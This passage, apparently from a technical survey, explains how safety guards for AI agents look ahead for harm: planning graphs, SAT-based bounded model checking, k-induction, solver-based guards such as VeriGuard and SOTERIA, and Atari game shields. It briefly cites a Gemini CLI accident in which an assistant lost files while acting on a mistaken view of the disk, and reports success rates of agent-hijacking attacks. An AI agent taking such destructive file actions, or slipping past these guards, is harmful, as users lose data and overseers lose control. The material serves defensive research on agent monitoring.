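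If the horizon counts single actions, it matters that several actions can share a layer. Layer 2 covers every sequence of two actions but also some longer ones, so an alarm at layer 2 can occur even when two actions aren't enough to cause harm, as in this example.

*A Tutorial on Planning Graph–Based Reachability Heuristics* (Bryce and Kambhampati, 2007) describes a *serial* planning graph, which removes the ambiguity by making every pair of real actions mutex. "Gone" and "mounted" are then mutex at layer 1, since the agent has had time for only one action. As a result, "gone" and "unbacked" are correctly mutex at layer 2 and compatible at layer 3. However, a serial graph needs many more mutexes and takes longer to level off, so planners seldom use one.

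The layer at which harm first appears could also measure the safety margin. In the serial graph, harm starts three actions away. It is two actions away after the agent mounts the drive, and one after the agent erases the drive. But the sensible plan, "mount, archive, delete", also ends one action away from harm, because the thesis then exists only on a mounted drive. A rule that harm must stay at least two actions away would stop the agent from finishing its job.

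### Why a clear layer is proof

If a harmful fact is missing from fact layer k, or if two harmful facts are mutex there, no sequence of up to k actions can lead to the harmful state. This is because after any j actions that the agent can carry out, every true fact appears in fact layer j, and no two of those facts are mutex there.

This holds at the start, because layer 0 lists exactly the facts that are true and has no mutexes. Suppose it holds after j − 1 actions, and the agent takes one more. That action's preconditions are all true, so they appear in layer j − 1 with no mutexes between them, and the action appears in the next action layer. Every fact that is true afterwards is either an effect of the action or a fact it left unchanged, which a no-op carries forward. The action can't interfere with those no-ops, because it doesn't remove the facts they carry. The action and the no-ops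 can't have competing needs either, because everything they need was true at the same moment. So every resulting fact appears in layer j, and no two of them are mutex.

Shorter sequences need no separate check because facts never leave the graph, and two facts that have stopped being mutex never become mutex again. A harm that was possible at an earlier layer would therefore still appear at layer k.

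A planning graph can rule out harm within a few steps, but it can't confirm that harm is reachable. The harm may be unreachable even if all the harmful facts are present and no two are mutex. Bryce and Kambhampati describe the graph as an envelope around the states the agent can reach. It contains every reachable state, but also some combinations of facts that could never occur, or could not occur so soon. In their extreme example, an action has 100 preconditions and the agent needs a separate action to achieve each one. The action's result appears at layer 2, although reaching it takes 101 actions.

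Bryce and Kambhampati also note that the graph's estimates stay valid when a program finds only some of the mutexes, as long as every mutex it marks is correct. A guard with little time can therefore stop looking for mutexes early, and the worst outcome is more false alarms. A single incorrect mutex is far more serious because it could hide a real path to harm.

### A false alarm that pairs cannot clear

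Suppose an agent maintains three replicas of a database, and they must never all be offline at once. Shutting down a replica uses up one of two maintenance tokens, and no action creates new tokens. The agent can shut down at most two replicas, so the harm is impossible.

A planning graph still flags the harm as possible. After one layer, all three "offline" facts are present and no two are mutex, because any two shutdowns can each use one of the two tokens. Adding layers doesn't help, since a pair that isn't mutex never becomes mutex later. A serial graph would only delay the flag until layer 2.

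The backward search does rule out shutting down all three replicas. With one layer, Graphplan assigns the first token to one shutdown and the second token to another, then finds that every way of shutting down the third replica interferes with one of those. It swaps the tokens and fails again, which exhausts the options. With more layers, the shutdowns could happen at different times, so Graphplan has more combinations to try, but every attempt fails for lack of a third token.

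Blum and Furst give a similar example with three toy blocks. Block A could sit on B, B on C, or C on A. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, because the stack would form a loop.

One remedy is to track triples of facts as well as pairs. *Admissible Heuristics for Optimal Planning* (Haslum and Geffner, 2000) defines a family of estimates based on sets of up to m facts. Each estimate gives a minimum cost for reaching a set of facts, and approximates the cost of a larger set by the cost of its most expensive subset of size m. For plans with parallel actions, m = 2 gives the same estimate as Graphplan's mutexes. With m = 3, the method would rule out having two replicas offline and a token left over, so it would correctly rule out the agent ever taking the third replica offline.

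The amount of computation grows exponentially with m. A thousand facts make about 500,000 pairs but 166 million triples. Haslum and Geffner tested their method only up to pairs. No fixed value of m is enough for every problem. With ten replicas and nine tokens, for example, any nine replicas can be offline together, so the check would have to consider sets of ten to show that the harm is impossible.

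Blum and Furst show that finding every pairwise mutex can be as hard as planning itself. If we split the goals of any planning problem into two halves and create one artificial goal to represent each half, the two artificial goals are mutex exactly when the original problem has no solution. A fast check will therefore raise some false alarms unless a slower check handles the doubtful cases.

A counting argument can clear some of them with little computation. If a harmful state consists of five facts, none of which is true yet, and no two can become true in the same step, the harm needs at least five steps. A check with k = 4 can therefore clear it, even if every pair of facts looks possible after two steps. Blum and Furst added this test because mutexes work badly on problems such as visiting many places that are all connected to each other. Finding the largest group of such facts is hard,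 but any group gives a valid minimum number of steps, so a quick method that finds a reasonably large one is enough.

### When the graph stops changing

Since facts never leave the graph and mutexes never return, the graph can change only a limited number of times. Eventually two successive fact layers are identical, and every later layer is the same. Blum and Furst call a graph at this point *levelled off*. If the harmful facts are still missing or mutex by then, the agent can't cause the harm in any number of steps.

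The disk-cleaning graph levels off at layer 2. Its four mutexes leave six consistent combinations of facts, which are exactly the six states the agent can reach, so the levelled-off graph loses no information in a world this small.

If the designer withdraws the agent's permission to mount the drive, "mounted" never appears in the graph, so the agent can never erase the drive. The graph levels off at layer 1 without "unbacked", which proves that this agent can't lose the thesis, whatever it plans and however long it runs, as long as nobody else mounts the drive. A planning graph could be especially useful for choosing permissions, because the designer can compare sets of them before the agent starts work. The designer can also test several harmful states against one graph, since the graph depends on the starting state and the available actions.

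Blum and Furst saw this kind of result when they tested Graphplan on three versions of the "monkey and bananas" puzzle, in which a monkey has to move objects around to reach food. One version has no solution. Its graph had levelled off after seven steps with two of the goals still mutex, so Graphplan reported that no plan existed without doing any search. This took 2.8 seconds on a workstation of the time. On a solvable problem about changing a flat tyre, Graphplan took just over a second to find a 12-step plan with 19 actions, using a graph of only 786 entries. Blum and Furst attribute more of the program's speed to mutexes than to any other feature.

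The replica graph also levels off, but with the alarm still on. To prove that no plan exists in such cases, Graphplan records every set of goals it has failed to achieve at each layer. After the graph has levelled off, it adds one layer at a time, searching again after each. If a further search adds no new failed set at the layer where the graph levelled off, the program can stop, because any plan would have to pass through one of the failed sets, before that through another, and so on back to the start, where none of them holds. Blum and Furst prove that this test eventually succeeds for every unsolvable problem. However, the number of failed sets can be exponential in the size of the layer, so the test may take too long for an agent that is waiting to run a command.

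### Proving that no harmful plan exists

Planning researchers call a problem with no plan *unsolvable*. When the goal is harm, unsolvable is the desired result, but it is harder to verify than a harmful plan. A validator can confirm a harmful plan by running through its steps. When a program reports that no such plan exists, there is no single sequence to inspect, and a bug could have made the program miss a harmful plan.

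Some planners can produce a certificate, a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates showing that no plan costs less than a given amount, B. Each certificate uses an *invariant*, a statement about states and costs that is true at the start and stays true whatever action the agent takes. If the invariant is false for every goal state reached at a cost below B, no plan can cost less than B.

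If every action costs 1, the goal is the harmful state and B = k + 1, where k is the safety horizon, the certificate shows that harm takes more than k actions. The proof for planning graphs has the same form, with the invariant that, after j actions, every true fact appears in layer j and no two true facts are mutex there. A guard that cleared an agent with a planning graph could, in principle, output the layers as evidence for another program to check.

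Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, write that certifying unsolvability is much harder than validating a plan, and that certificates are in practice exponentially long unless their designers take great care. Their work covers planning in which actions take time and can overlap, as when one script deletes files while another backs them up. A planner may have to translate such a problem into another formal language before proving anything, and an error in the translation would make the certificate worthless. A certificate may also mean little to a human reader. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) raises this concern, and breaks an unsolvable problem into sub-problems to explain where it fails.

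### Uncertain states and actions that gather information

A planning graph needs to start from a list of true facts, which an agent may not have. In the Gemini CLI accident, the assistant's information about the disk included a folder that didn't exist.

Smith and Weld's program, Conformant Graphplan, handles uncertainty by building a separate graph for each state the world might be in. It looks for a *conformant* plan, one that works in all of those states without the agent checking which is the real one. In their test problem, a bomb is hidden in one of several packages. Dunking the right package in a toilet disarms the bomb, so a plan that dunks every package works wherever the bomb is. If each dunking clogs the toilet, the agent also has to flush between dunkings.

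A safety check can use the same graphs, but it should raise an alarm if *any* of them shows that harm is possible. Conformant Graphplan, given harm as its goal, would find only plans that cause harm in every possible world. Suppose nobody knows whether the thesis has a backup, and the check looks one action ahead. Deleting the thesis is harmless with a backup but disastrous without one, so Conformant Graphplan would find no plan. In the Gemini CLI case, the graph for the world without the folder would have shown a lost file after two moves, provided that the action model described what a move does when its destination is missing.

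The main drawback is that each independent uncertain fact doubles the number of graphs. Smith and Weld measured the effect by adding irrelevant uncertain facts to a problem with four packages and one toilet. Their program took 0.057 seconds with no extra facts, 0.33 seconds with one and 9.1 seconds with two. With three, it found no solution within five minutes. These times include the search for a plan, so building the graphs alone would take less time.

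A harm check can use less computation by building a single graph whose first layer contains every fact that might be true. The program marks two of these facts as mutex only if no possible starting state contains both. The guarantee still holds because each possible starting state fits inside the first layer. However, this method raises more false alarms, because the graph may combine facts from different starting states.

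Actions with uncertain outcomes raise a similar problem. In Conformant Graphplan, an action with two possible outcomes generally splits each possible world in two. A harm check can avoid this by treating each outcome as a separate action. For example, "create the folder" becomes two actions, one that succeeds and one that fails, and the graph includes the consequences of both.

*Extending Graphplan to Handle Uncertainty & Sensing Actions* (Weld, Anderson and Smith, 1998) adds actions that gather information. The paper's program, Sensory Graphplan, produces branching plans, such as "check for a backup, then delete the thesis only if there is one". It distinguishes finding out whether a fact is true from making it true. A guard that confused the two might treat checking for a backup as creating one.

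Sensing makes little difference to the reachability question, because a reckless agent could take the harmful branch without looking. It matters much more for the continuation question of whether the agent still has a safe way to carry on. An agent that doesn't know whether a backup exists may have no fixed sequence of actions that is both safe and useful, but it may have a good plan that begins by checking.

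### Planning graphs and current agents

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no safety check for AI agents that uses a planning graph. The search didn't cover news, company blogs or other web pages, so it could have missed a system in commercial use.

The closest related work found is *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that set themselves new goals during long tasks. Before authorising a new goal, the system checks whether the effects the agent could still reach remain within the task its user approved. When exact checking isn't practical, the system can use a simplified model that includes everything reachable and possibly more. As with a planning graph, a cruder model should produce more doubtful cases but not let unsafe goals through. The system labels the doubtful cases "Indeterminate" and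 keeps the path that caused the doubt, so an operator can refine only the relevant part of the model. A newly observed state can invalidate an earlier approval, and a guard based on a planning graph would have to rebuild its graph for the same reason.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a method that plans how to complete a request by searching through combinations of an agent's tools, and that can certify when a request is impossible. In a variant where a language model writes the plan, a failure shows only that the model didn't find a valid plan. Similarly, if a safety guard asks a language model how an agent could cause harm and the model finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the agent is safe. By contrast, a clear layer in a planning graph proves that the agent can't cause harm within that many steps, provided the action model is right.

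Another variant plans with a graph of which tools depend on which. It ignores which facts actions remove, so some of its plans can fail because an early action removes something a later one needs. In a harm check, ignoring these conflicts would only produce false alarms, as long as the graph still included losses such as "gone" and "unbacked" as facts.

Several recent robot systems use other kinds of graphs. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) arranges safety rules in a graph and uses a language model to check whether each part of a plan obeys them. It also checks the user's instruction for parts that are acceptable on their own but hazardous together. *GAVEL* (2026) uses a graph-based model of a robot's surroundings to predict the effects of nine basic actions, such as grasping and opening. It repairs faulty plans where it can and otherwise sends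 a description of the fault back to the language model. Both systems test plans that a language model has proposed, without examining what else the robot could do.

The most likely reason for the gap is that a planning graph needs a description of everything the agent can do, and nobody has written one for a full command line. The technique itself is well established. Bryce and Kambhampati report that 15 of the 22 teams in the 2006 International Planning Competition used planning graphs to guide their searches. A planning graph could serve as a quick first check for an agent with a few dozen well-described tools, such as one that manages databases or backups. If the layer at the horizon rules out harm, the agent can proceed with no further search. If it doesn't, Graphplan's backward search can look for a real path to harm, or the guard can encode the same question for a logic solver.

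## Exhaustive search by logic solvers, and its cost

A logic solver can settle alarms that planning graphs leave unresolved, such as the one about three database replicas that could never all go offline. The check encodes whether harm can occur within k steps as one long formula of true-or-false variables, and the solver searches for values that make the formula true.

The simplest tool for this is a SAT solver (short for "satisfiability"). It either finds values for all the variables that make the formula true, called a *satisfying assignment*, or proves that none exist, in which case the formula is *unsatisfiable*. It picks a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and backtracks when it hits a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction, which rules out many similar attempts at once.

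*Planning as Satisfiability* (Kautz and Selman, 1992) introduced this method to find useful plans. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) developed a version called *bounded model checking* to find faults in systems such as circuit designs. Model checking means testing all the possible behaviour of a system against a rule. Earlier tools stored the whole set of reachable states in a compressed form and often ran out of memory. Bounded model checking looks only for a violation within k steps, and raises k if it finds none. An agent check can use either approach, treating a harmful state as the goal of a plan or as a fault in a system.

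### Writing k steps as one formula

The formula has three parts: the starting state, a copy of the action rules for each step, and the claim that harm occurs at some step. For the disk-cleaning agent, let D0, B0 and M0 stand for "thesis on disk", "thesis backed up" and "drive mounted" at the start, and D1, B1 and M1 for the same facts after one step. The variable delete1 is true if the agent deletes the thesis at step 1, and so on for the other actions. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", → means "implies", and ↔ means "exactly when". For k = 2, all of these lines must be true together:

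```
Start:   D0 ∧ B0 ∧ ¬M0

Step 1:  delete1 → D0
         erase1 → (M0 ∧ B0)
         archive1 → (D0 ∧ M0)
         D1 ↔ (D0 ∧ ¬delete1)
         M1 ↔ (M0 ∨ mount1)
         B1 ↔ (archive1 ∨ (B0 ∧ ¬erase1))
         at most one of delete1, mount1, erase1, archive1

Step 2:  delete2 → D1
         erase2 → (M1 ∧ B1)
         archive2 → (D1 ∧ M1)
         D2 ↔ (D1 ∧ ¬delete2)
         M2 ↔ (M1 ∨ mount2)
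         B2 ↔ (archive2 ∨ (B1 ∧ ¬erase2))
         at most one of delete2, mount2, erase2, archive2

Harm:    (¬D1 ∧ ¬B1) ∨ (¬D2 ∧ ¬B2)
```

In each step, the first three lines are preconditions. The next three give the effects and keep every fact unchanged unless an action changes it. If the line for B1 were missing, the solver could make the backup vanish without any action causing it and report a harm that can't happen.

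"At most one" lets the agent do nothing at a step. If the formula required an action at every step, the solver could miss a harm that left the agent with no available actions, because the sequence leading to that harm could not be extended to the full length.

This formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver can prove it without guessing much. The drive isn't mounted at the start, so the agent can't erase it at step 1. The backup therefore survives step 1, which rules out harm at that step. For harm to occur at step 2, the agent must erase the drive then. Because it can take only one action per step, it must already have deleted the thesis at step 1. But it must also have mounted the drive at step 1, so no sequence of two actions can cause the harm.

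For k = 3, the formula keeps everything except the harm line and adds a third copy of the rules:

```
Step 3:  delete3 → D2
         erase3 → (M2 ∧ B2)
         archive3 → (D2 ∧ M2)
         D3 ↔ (D2 ∧ ¬delete3)
         M3 ↔ (M2 ∨ mount3)
         B3 ↔ (archive3 ∨ (B2 ∧ ¬erase3))
         at most one of delete3, mount3, erase3, archive3

Harm:    (¬D1 ∧ ¬B1) ∨ (¬D2 ∧ ¬B2) ∨ (¬D3 ∧ ¬B3)
```

Now a satisfying assignment exists. One sets mount1, erase2 and delete3 to true and every other action to false, which gives these facts:

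| After step | Action taken | On disk | Backed up | Mounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | True | True | False |
| 1 | Mount | True | True | True |
| 2 | Erase | True | False | True |
| 3 | Delete | False | False | True |

The assignment is a counterexample trace, which a plan validator can confirm independently. The check had already found no counterexample at k = 2, so no shorter one exists.

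The guard can answer the other two safety questions by changing the formula slightly. To check one written plan, it fixes the action variables to match the plan. To find out whether a proposed action leaves a safe way to continue, it fixes that action and replaces the harm line with "no harm at any step". A satisfying assignment then describes a safe continuation.

The formula stays small, with 17 variables at k = 2 and 24 at k = 3, because each extra step adds only seven. But the number of possible assignments grows from about 131,000 to almost 17 million. The solver is designed to avoid trying most of them, and its running time depends on how many it can skip.

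### From "not within k steps" to "never"

An unsatisfiable formula rules out harm only up to the horizon. One way to rule it out forever is to choose a horizon long enough to cover every state the agent can reach. The shortest such horizon is called the *completeness threshold*. For instance, if no reachable state is more than 20 steps away, an unsatisfiable formula at k = 20 means harm can never happen.

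The disk-cleaning agent can reach all six of its states within three actions. If the designer withdraws its permission to mount the drive, it can reach only two states, one with the thesis on disk and one with it deleted, and the threshold falls to one. A one-step formula then gives the same guarantee as the planning graph did.

With n yes-or-no facts, though, the threshold can be as high as 2ⁿ − 1, for example if the agent's actions work like a binary counter that runs through every combination. It is often much lower. Suppose an agent has thirty files with backups on one drive, and can delete each file or erase each backup separately. The number of conceivable states is huge, but the agent can get to any reachable state in at most 61 actions (one to mount the drive, up to thirty deletions and up to thirty erasures). However, working out the exact threshold in advance can be harder than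 the original check.

A solver can establish a safe upper limit on search depth by looking for a path of length k that never visits the same state twice. If there isn't one, every reachable state must be fewer than k steps from the start. But the longest path without repeats can be far longer than the shortest path to the most distant state, so this limit may be too high to use.

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking Safety Properties Using Induction and a SAT-Solver*, offer another route, now known as *k-induction*. It has two parts:

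- The first k states on every path from the actual starting state are harmless.
- Whenever k harmless states occur in a row, starting from anywhere, the next state is also harmless.

If both parts are true, harm can never happen, because any k harmless states in a row guarantee that the next state is also harmless. A solver tests each part by searching for a counterexample.

The second part often fails because it allows any harmless state as its start, including states the agent could never reach. For the agent that can't mount the drive, with k = 1, the solver finds a counterexample in which the thesis is on disk without a backup and the agent deletes it. The agent could never get into that position. Increasing k doesn't help, because the test also includes unreachable states in which the drive is already mounted. From those states, the agent can erase and archive the thesis any number of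 times before finally losing it.

Requiring all the states in the run to be different removes these loops, and the proof then succeeds at k = 4. A better fix is to prove the stronger invariant "the drive is unmounted and the thesis has a backup". This is true at the start, no permitted action can break it, and it rules out the harm, so the proof works with k = 1.

For a larger system, finding a suitable invariant can take a lot of expertise or computing time, and ruling out repeated states instead may need an enormous k. Either proof also needs a complete action model, but a real agent can create new files, install programs and contact other machines. More fundamentally, an agent with useful permissions can usually cause serious harm, so the claim that it never can is false. Like planning graphs, these proofs are most useful for choosing permissions before deployment, when a designer can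 wait hours for an answer.

### What the complexity results mean for k

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of their descriptions. For STRIPS-style actions and a known starting state, the difficulty of a check depends heavily on whether it covers one plan or all of them, and on whether the plans have a length limit.

| Question | Complexity |
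|---|---|
| Does this written plan reach harm? | Polynomial time |
| Could any plan reach harm, if its length is at most polynomial in the size of the description? | NP-complete |
| Could any plan of any length reach harm? | PSPACE-complete |

Because checking one plan takes a single pass, there is little reason to choose a k shorter than the plan.

When there are many possible plans and a length limit, deciding whether any plan causes harm is in NP, the class of problems for which someone can quickly confirm a "yes" answer given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a harmful plan. The problem is also NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, because an agent's actions can imitate any logic formula. One set of actions gives each variable a value, and another marks each part of the formula that has become true. If harm means "every part is marked", the agent can cause it exactly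 when the formula is satisfiable. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) showed that satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP. No known method solves all NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

A small, fixed k can make exhaustive search practical. With 20 available actions and k = 3, there are at most 8,000 full-length sequences, and a computer can try them all. With k = 6, there are up to 64 million. For any fixed k, the time grows polynomially with the number of actions, but the exponent is k. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (Bäckström, Chen and colleagues, 2012) showed that planning with a length limit is W[2]-complete, which implies that probably no general method can keep the exponent from growing with k.

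These are worst cases, and solvers often do much better. They routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, yet can fail to finish in a reasonable time on much smaller ones. For example, if ten replicas each need one of nine maintenance tokens, the check is a version of the pigeonhole problem, which is to fit ten pigeons into nine holes with no sharing. Haken (1985), in *The Intractability of Resolution*, proved that, for the standard encoding, the kind of proof ordinary SAT solvers build grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver that can count would find the answer immediately. The time a check takes may therefore depend as much on the type of solver as on k.

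Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when plan length is unlimited. PSPACE covers problems that need only polynomial memory, though they may take exponential time. The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, so keeping the tools simple isn't enough to make the problem easy. The problem is harder than with a length limit partly because the shortest harmful plan can be exponentially long, as with the binary counter, so even writing it down could take too long.

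Uncertainty hardly changes the question of whether any sequence of actions could cause harm, because the solver can choose the worst starting state and outcomes along with the actions. But it makes a fixed plan harder to check, because following one sequence of states is no longer enough. When an action's effects depend on unknown facts, deciding whether any possible starting state leads to harm is NP-complete, and 40 independent yes-or-no unknowns give about a trillion starting states.

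Finding a conformant plan is harder still, because the plan must work for every possible starting state and outcome, whereas a search for failure needs to find only one bad combination. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, showed that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete when plan length is unlimited, meaning it can require exponential memory. A guard that must guarantee a safe way out under uncertainty will probably need a much shorter horizon than one that only checks for possible harm.

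### Solvers in guards for language-model agents

Most recent solver-based guards avoid searching over everything an agent could do. Some use the solver to check the guard's own code, others the agent's next action, and others a plan the agent has written.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) checks the guard's code. A language model turns a safety request in plain English into a short Python program that allows or denies actions, along with formal conditions for the program to meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks likely interpretations if no user is available, and runs automatically generated tests. Nagini, a verification tool for Python, then tries to prove that the program meets its conditions, and any failure goes back to the language model for correction.

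All of this happens before the agent starts work. While the agent runs, another language model reads its output and extracts the details that the verified program needs, such as the recipient of an email. The program then judges each action individually, without looking ahead to later ones. The proof covers the program's logic but not the extraction.

On a benchmark of attacks that try to hijack an agent, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 50–64% to zero with four language models. A much simpler guard, which just used a language model to judge whether each action broke the policy, also reduced it to zero. But with VeriGuard, the agents completed 57% to 85% of their tasks on average, 12 to 23 percentage points more than with the simpler guard.

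It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from formal verification. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before they added Nagini. A proof might still prevent rare errors that a benchmark doesn't contain, but the attack results can't show that. Users also have to check that the generated conditions match what they meant, because Nagini can prove only that the program meets those conditions.

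Other systems apply a solver to the agent's next action. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a guard that sends the record of past actions and the pending action to Z3, a solver that can reason about numbers and text as well as true-or-false variables. If the pending action breaks a rule, the guard blocks it and returns the evidence. Agent-C uses a similar type of solver while the language model is still writing a tool call, and steers the model towards a call that obeys the rules. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Agent-C raised GPT-5's rule compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. These systems can enforce rules about the order of actions, such as "check the customer's identity before issuing a refund", but they don't search several steps ahead.

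*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that verifies a whole plan before the agent calls any tools. The plan is a small program with branches. For example, an airline agent might look up a reservation, calculate its age, and cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The age is unknown until the agent looks up the reservation, so a plain simulation would have to guess it. The verifier instead considers every value the tool could return.

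It does this by updating a logical description of what could be true at each step. After the lookup, the description includes the tool's guarantees about its results. On the branch that cancels the reservation, it also includes "the age is at most 24 hours". The verifier keeps a log of the tool calls on each path and requires every policy rule to hold at the end of every path. Suppose the policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown. The plan above never makes that check, so Dafny, a verification tool that uses Z3, rejects it and identifies the broken rule. The language model can then revise the plan up to eight times.

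The verifier doesn't need a separate k because it covers the entire plan, but it rejects plans that loop back to an earlier step. It also saves work by treating standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation, as single steps that it has already verified. In one comparison, this cut the median plan from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without these procedures.

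He and colleagues tested the system with four language models on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders and computer files. It never broke any of the 98 formal rules, while the other guards followed every rule in at most 93% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. Even with this system, no model completed more than 19% of the file tasks.

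The verified plan doesn't explain the zero violations. The system also has a monitor that checks each tool call against the rules just before it runs, without using a solver. In a test on the airline tasks, the researchers added the components in stages and counted violations:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
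| Verified plan with ready-made procedures | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Verification made little difference to the number of violations, because the agent could depart from its plan and some plans were only partly verified. The monitor blocked actions that broke a rule. The system has a stricter mode that allows only the actions in a fully verified plan, but the main results don't use it.

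The plan seems mainly to help the agent finish its work, since it can provide another route when the monitor blocks an action. It can also catch problems that a monitor would detect too late. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, a monitor can't determine at the time of the write whether the agent will do so, but the verifier can make sure the plan includes this step.

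The size of the benefit is uncertain. The main results come from one attempt per task. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, the system completed 50.8% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a monitor with no verified plan. The confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers also corrected and added some rules while auditing the results. With GPT-5.4-mini, planning raised the average cost of an airline task from about 3 cents with no guard to 12.5 cents, but file tasks cost less with planning than with no guard.

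The formula for k steps appears most directly in *MANTRA* (2026), which uses it to build tests for agents rather than to stop them. The system describes the same procedure in two ways, as a list of checks and as a model of how the procedure works. A solver then searches for a sequence of steps, up to a set length, that satisfies one description but violates the other. Any such sequence shows that at least one description is wrong. A guard's designer could use the same technique to test harm rules before relying on them.

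*Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions. None of the 38 studies it covers applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as fixing a software bug, which can take hundreds of actions. For now, a solver that must answer while an agent waits is likely to work best on a few steps or on a short plan built from larger pieces that are already verified.

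### When the search stops early

An agent can't wait indefinitely for a guard to finish checking, so practical systems limit the search. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* describes a planner that stops after expanding 2,048 states, where expanding a state means generating every state one action away. The planner shows how a limit affects a guarantee, although it isn't a safety check and doesn't use a logic solver.

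The planner examines states in order of their distance from the start, so any plan it finds is as short as possible. If it runs out of new states, it has proved that no plan exists under its model of the tools. If it hits the limit first, the search "certifies nothing", in the paper's words.

The search can reach its limit even on simple requests. Suppose a user asks for 11 independent tasks that the agent can do immediately. At any point, each task is either finished or not, so there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations, and the search can just reach the last one. With a twelfth task, the search hits the limit, although the agent could complete all twelve in any order. In the experiments with one language model, 11% of turns ended either with a proof that no plan existed or at the limit. The paper doesn't measure how many were proofs.

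If harm is the goal of such a search, hitting the limit means that the agent might or might not be able to cause it. A capped search can still prove something about a shorter horizon. Suppose 20 actions are available in every state and each leads to a new state. There are 421 states within two actions of the start and 8,421 within three. A search that expands 2,048 of them will get through all 421, and in doing so will generate every state three actions away. If it tests each state as soon as it generates it, it can rule out harm within three actions, but not within four. (A simulator that runs the actions instead of reasoning about them faces the same growth in possible paths.)

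A solver can keep a partial result in the same way if it raises k one step at a time. If it proves that no harm occurs within five steps and then runs out of time on six, the guard can still use the five-step proof, whereas a solver that starts at k = 6 and times out leaves the guard with no proof.

The designer also has to decide what the guard does when the solver returns "unknown". Letting the agent proceed makes the check unsound, while blocking it will cause some false alarms, most often on complicated tasks, where searches take longest. He et al. give their verifier ten seconds for each state in a plan. If no plan passes in full, the agent continues with the best one available, but it receives a warning about the unproven rules and the monitor still checks every call.

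## Looking ahead in a simulator or a probabilistic model

Planning graphs and logic solvers work only if someone has written down what every action does. With a simulator, a check can instead try an action, inspect the result and return to the saved starting point. The clearest example is *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021), which describes a *shield* for agents that play Atari 2600 console games. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's action when look-ahead finds it unsafe. Nobody has an action model for these games because their rules are embedded in the original program code, but an emulator, a program that imitates the console, can run them exactly.

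### Running the game forward

The shield still needs a definition of harm. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, and each property labels every state of its game as safe or unsafe. Some properties use the score or the number of lives left, while others use the pixels on the screen. In Assault, a shooting game, the gun overheats if the player fires too often, and the label comes from the colour of a small bar on the screen. The pixel-based properties took the most work to write and were the most prone to mistakes.

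A path of length H is a sequence of actions and states that lasts H steps or until the game ends. It is safe if every state on it is safe. The shield allows an action if at least one safe path of length H begins with it. It then picks the allowed action that the agent ranks highest. This is the continuation question, with the proposed action counted as the first of the H steps.

The paper's introduction states the rule more strictly, requiring every path after an allowed action to be safe. With H = 3, this stricter rule would block both of the disk-cleaning agent's possible first steps, because each can lead to losing the thesis. Each step also has a harmless continuation, however, so the formal definition allows both.

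If no action begins a safe path, the shield lets the agent's original choice through. This doesn't break the formal guarantee, which requires a safe action only where one exists, but it leaves the agent unprotected when it is in the most danger. That does little damage in a game, but a guard for an agent with access to real files should probably stop and ask a person.

Giacobbe and Kroening first tested seven agents without a shield. The agents had learned to play by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case the score. Each agent played from 30 slightly different starting positions and satisfied a property only if all 30 runs stayed safe. Every agent violated 24 of the 43 properties, and all of them satisfied only 4. All seven violated even the overheating rule, which only required them to stop firing for a moment.

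According to the paper, a shield that looked three steps ahead repaired all the violated properties that the researchers considered simple. The main charts use five steps and cover two of the agents, DQN and IQN. For DQN, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run with or without the shield, and for IQN, 21 did. The shield succeeded mostly on properties where the mistake comes just before the damage, or which the agent already satisfied most of the time. One Bowling property forbids missing all the pins. The bad throw happens hundreds of frames before the miss, so a five-step search can't find the problem until the ball is already rolling the wrong way.

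Searching further ahead soon becomes impractical. With n actions available at each step, a search H steps ahead has up to n^H paths to try. An Atari controller allows 18 actions, which gives 5,832 paths for H = 3, about 1.9 million for H = 5 and about 3.6 trillion for H = 10. The shield usually avoids most of this work by simulating the agent's own choices first and trying alternatives only if those choices lead to harm. It also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next. But if no safe path exists, it still has to try them all.

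The search results are exact because the emulator used for looking ahead is the same program that runs the game. An agent in the real world rarely has an exact simulator of its environment.

### Learned simulators

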